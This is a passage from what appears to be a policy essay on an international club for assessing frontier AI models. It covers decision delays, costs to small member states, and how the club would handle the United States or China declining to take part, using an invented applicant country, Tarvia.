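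This would not remove the objection entirely. An importer that must give reasons only when it departs from a recommendation will find it safer to follow every one. Over time its officials may stop reading the evidence, and the secretariat, which answers to no voter, would then make the decision. The club should therefore require importers to give reasons for following a recommendation too, and longer reasons for departing from one. That would help, but a busy minister could still copy the reasons from the secretariat's report.

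### The cost of extra steps

In the invented case, dividing the work means the decision comes two months later than if a large importer decided alone, and about seven weeks later than if the members voted. If the leading models' time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by about 41% in those two months.

In return for the two months, correction is faster. The panel finishes 15 months after Tarvia applied, whereas one importer's courts take 27 months. Small importers also get a ruling a month sooner than they would alone. In an emergency, each importer could still suspend access without waiting for the other bodies.

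But five months is optimistic for gathering evidence about a whole regime, given that the American fisheries findings took almost four years. Each handover could also add more delay than the table allows, because a late institute would hold up the secretariat and every importer.

Creating the system would also take time. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made a similar criticism of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wanted governments to act now by enforcing existing European law and existing laws against computer attacks.

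A club is smaller than a worldwide agreement, and some of its members could begin before they had a treaty. Two institutes could retest the same model next year, and importers could agree on a common application form. The panel and the duty to give reasons would take longer, because national laws would have to give them force. Spielkamp's advice remains sound in the meantime, since the divided design depends on national regulators enforcing their laws.

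### What small states get for their money

A small member might object to paying for institutes, examiners, a secretariat and a panel that larger members dominate. Suppose the system costs $80 million a year and the small member pays 1%, or $800,000. If assessing a regime costs $1 million, the member would spend $20 million to judge 20 countries by itself. But it could probably copy a larger importer's rulings for almost nothing, so the system has to offer it something better than a list of approved countries to justify the $800,000.

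Under this arrangement, an importing state would get a vote on the test, a place for its own officials among the examiners, and evidence about models that nobody in the country could test. It would also keep the final decision for its own market, which it would lose if a members' vote bound everyone.

A small country outside the club has a stronger complaint. Tarvia has to satisfy a test it did not vote on, and its 15 regulators have to find time for the examiners. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* similarly argues that developed countries' dominance of the debate raises compliance costs for latecomers. For example, no African country took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty, although eleven countries from outside the organisation did, according to Schwab and colleagues.

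The club could charge poor applicants nothing, pay for temporary staff at their regulators during an assessment, and let outside countries nominate some of the examiners and panel members. This would reduce the cost and give outsiders some influence, but Tarvia would still have no vote, and members may not want to share control of the test with countries that have not yet passed it.

### If Washington or Beijing refuses to take part

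The United States and China could decline to answer any questions. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of advanced AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China has objected to closed, exclusive AI groupings (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Even the two countries' own plan to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating in mid-November. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that both countries put national advantage before cooperation, making international coordination nearly impossible.

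A club could still assess some of their models by recording the country as "not assessed" and letting its developers apply for approval of each model. The American developers that signed the Paris declaration might cooperate even if the US government did not. The club might also learn from Chinese experts. Beijing's AI safety institute helped write the World Internet Conference's report, which calls for coordinated evaluation and verification, though the report does not represent any government's position.

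The divided design would also keep an importer's political exemption for American models separate from the secretariat's recommendation.

Approving individual models would not show whether the American or Chinese government can stop a dangerous training run, and it might not make the models safer. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that developers can give strict markets better documents and sell the same model everywhere. They also cite a reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be costly for a company that signs the code.

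The larger problem is that each importer decides for itself, so Washington could press them one at a time. In November Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Several of these countries would be natural members of a club, and they have just tied themselves more closely to the country they would find hardest to judge. A binding vote would give them some protection, because no single government would be responsible for a refusal. Under the divided design, if the three largest importers exempted the United States, the other nine could refuse its models only by giving up products their neighbours still used.
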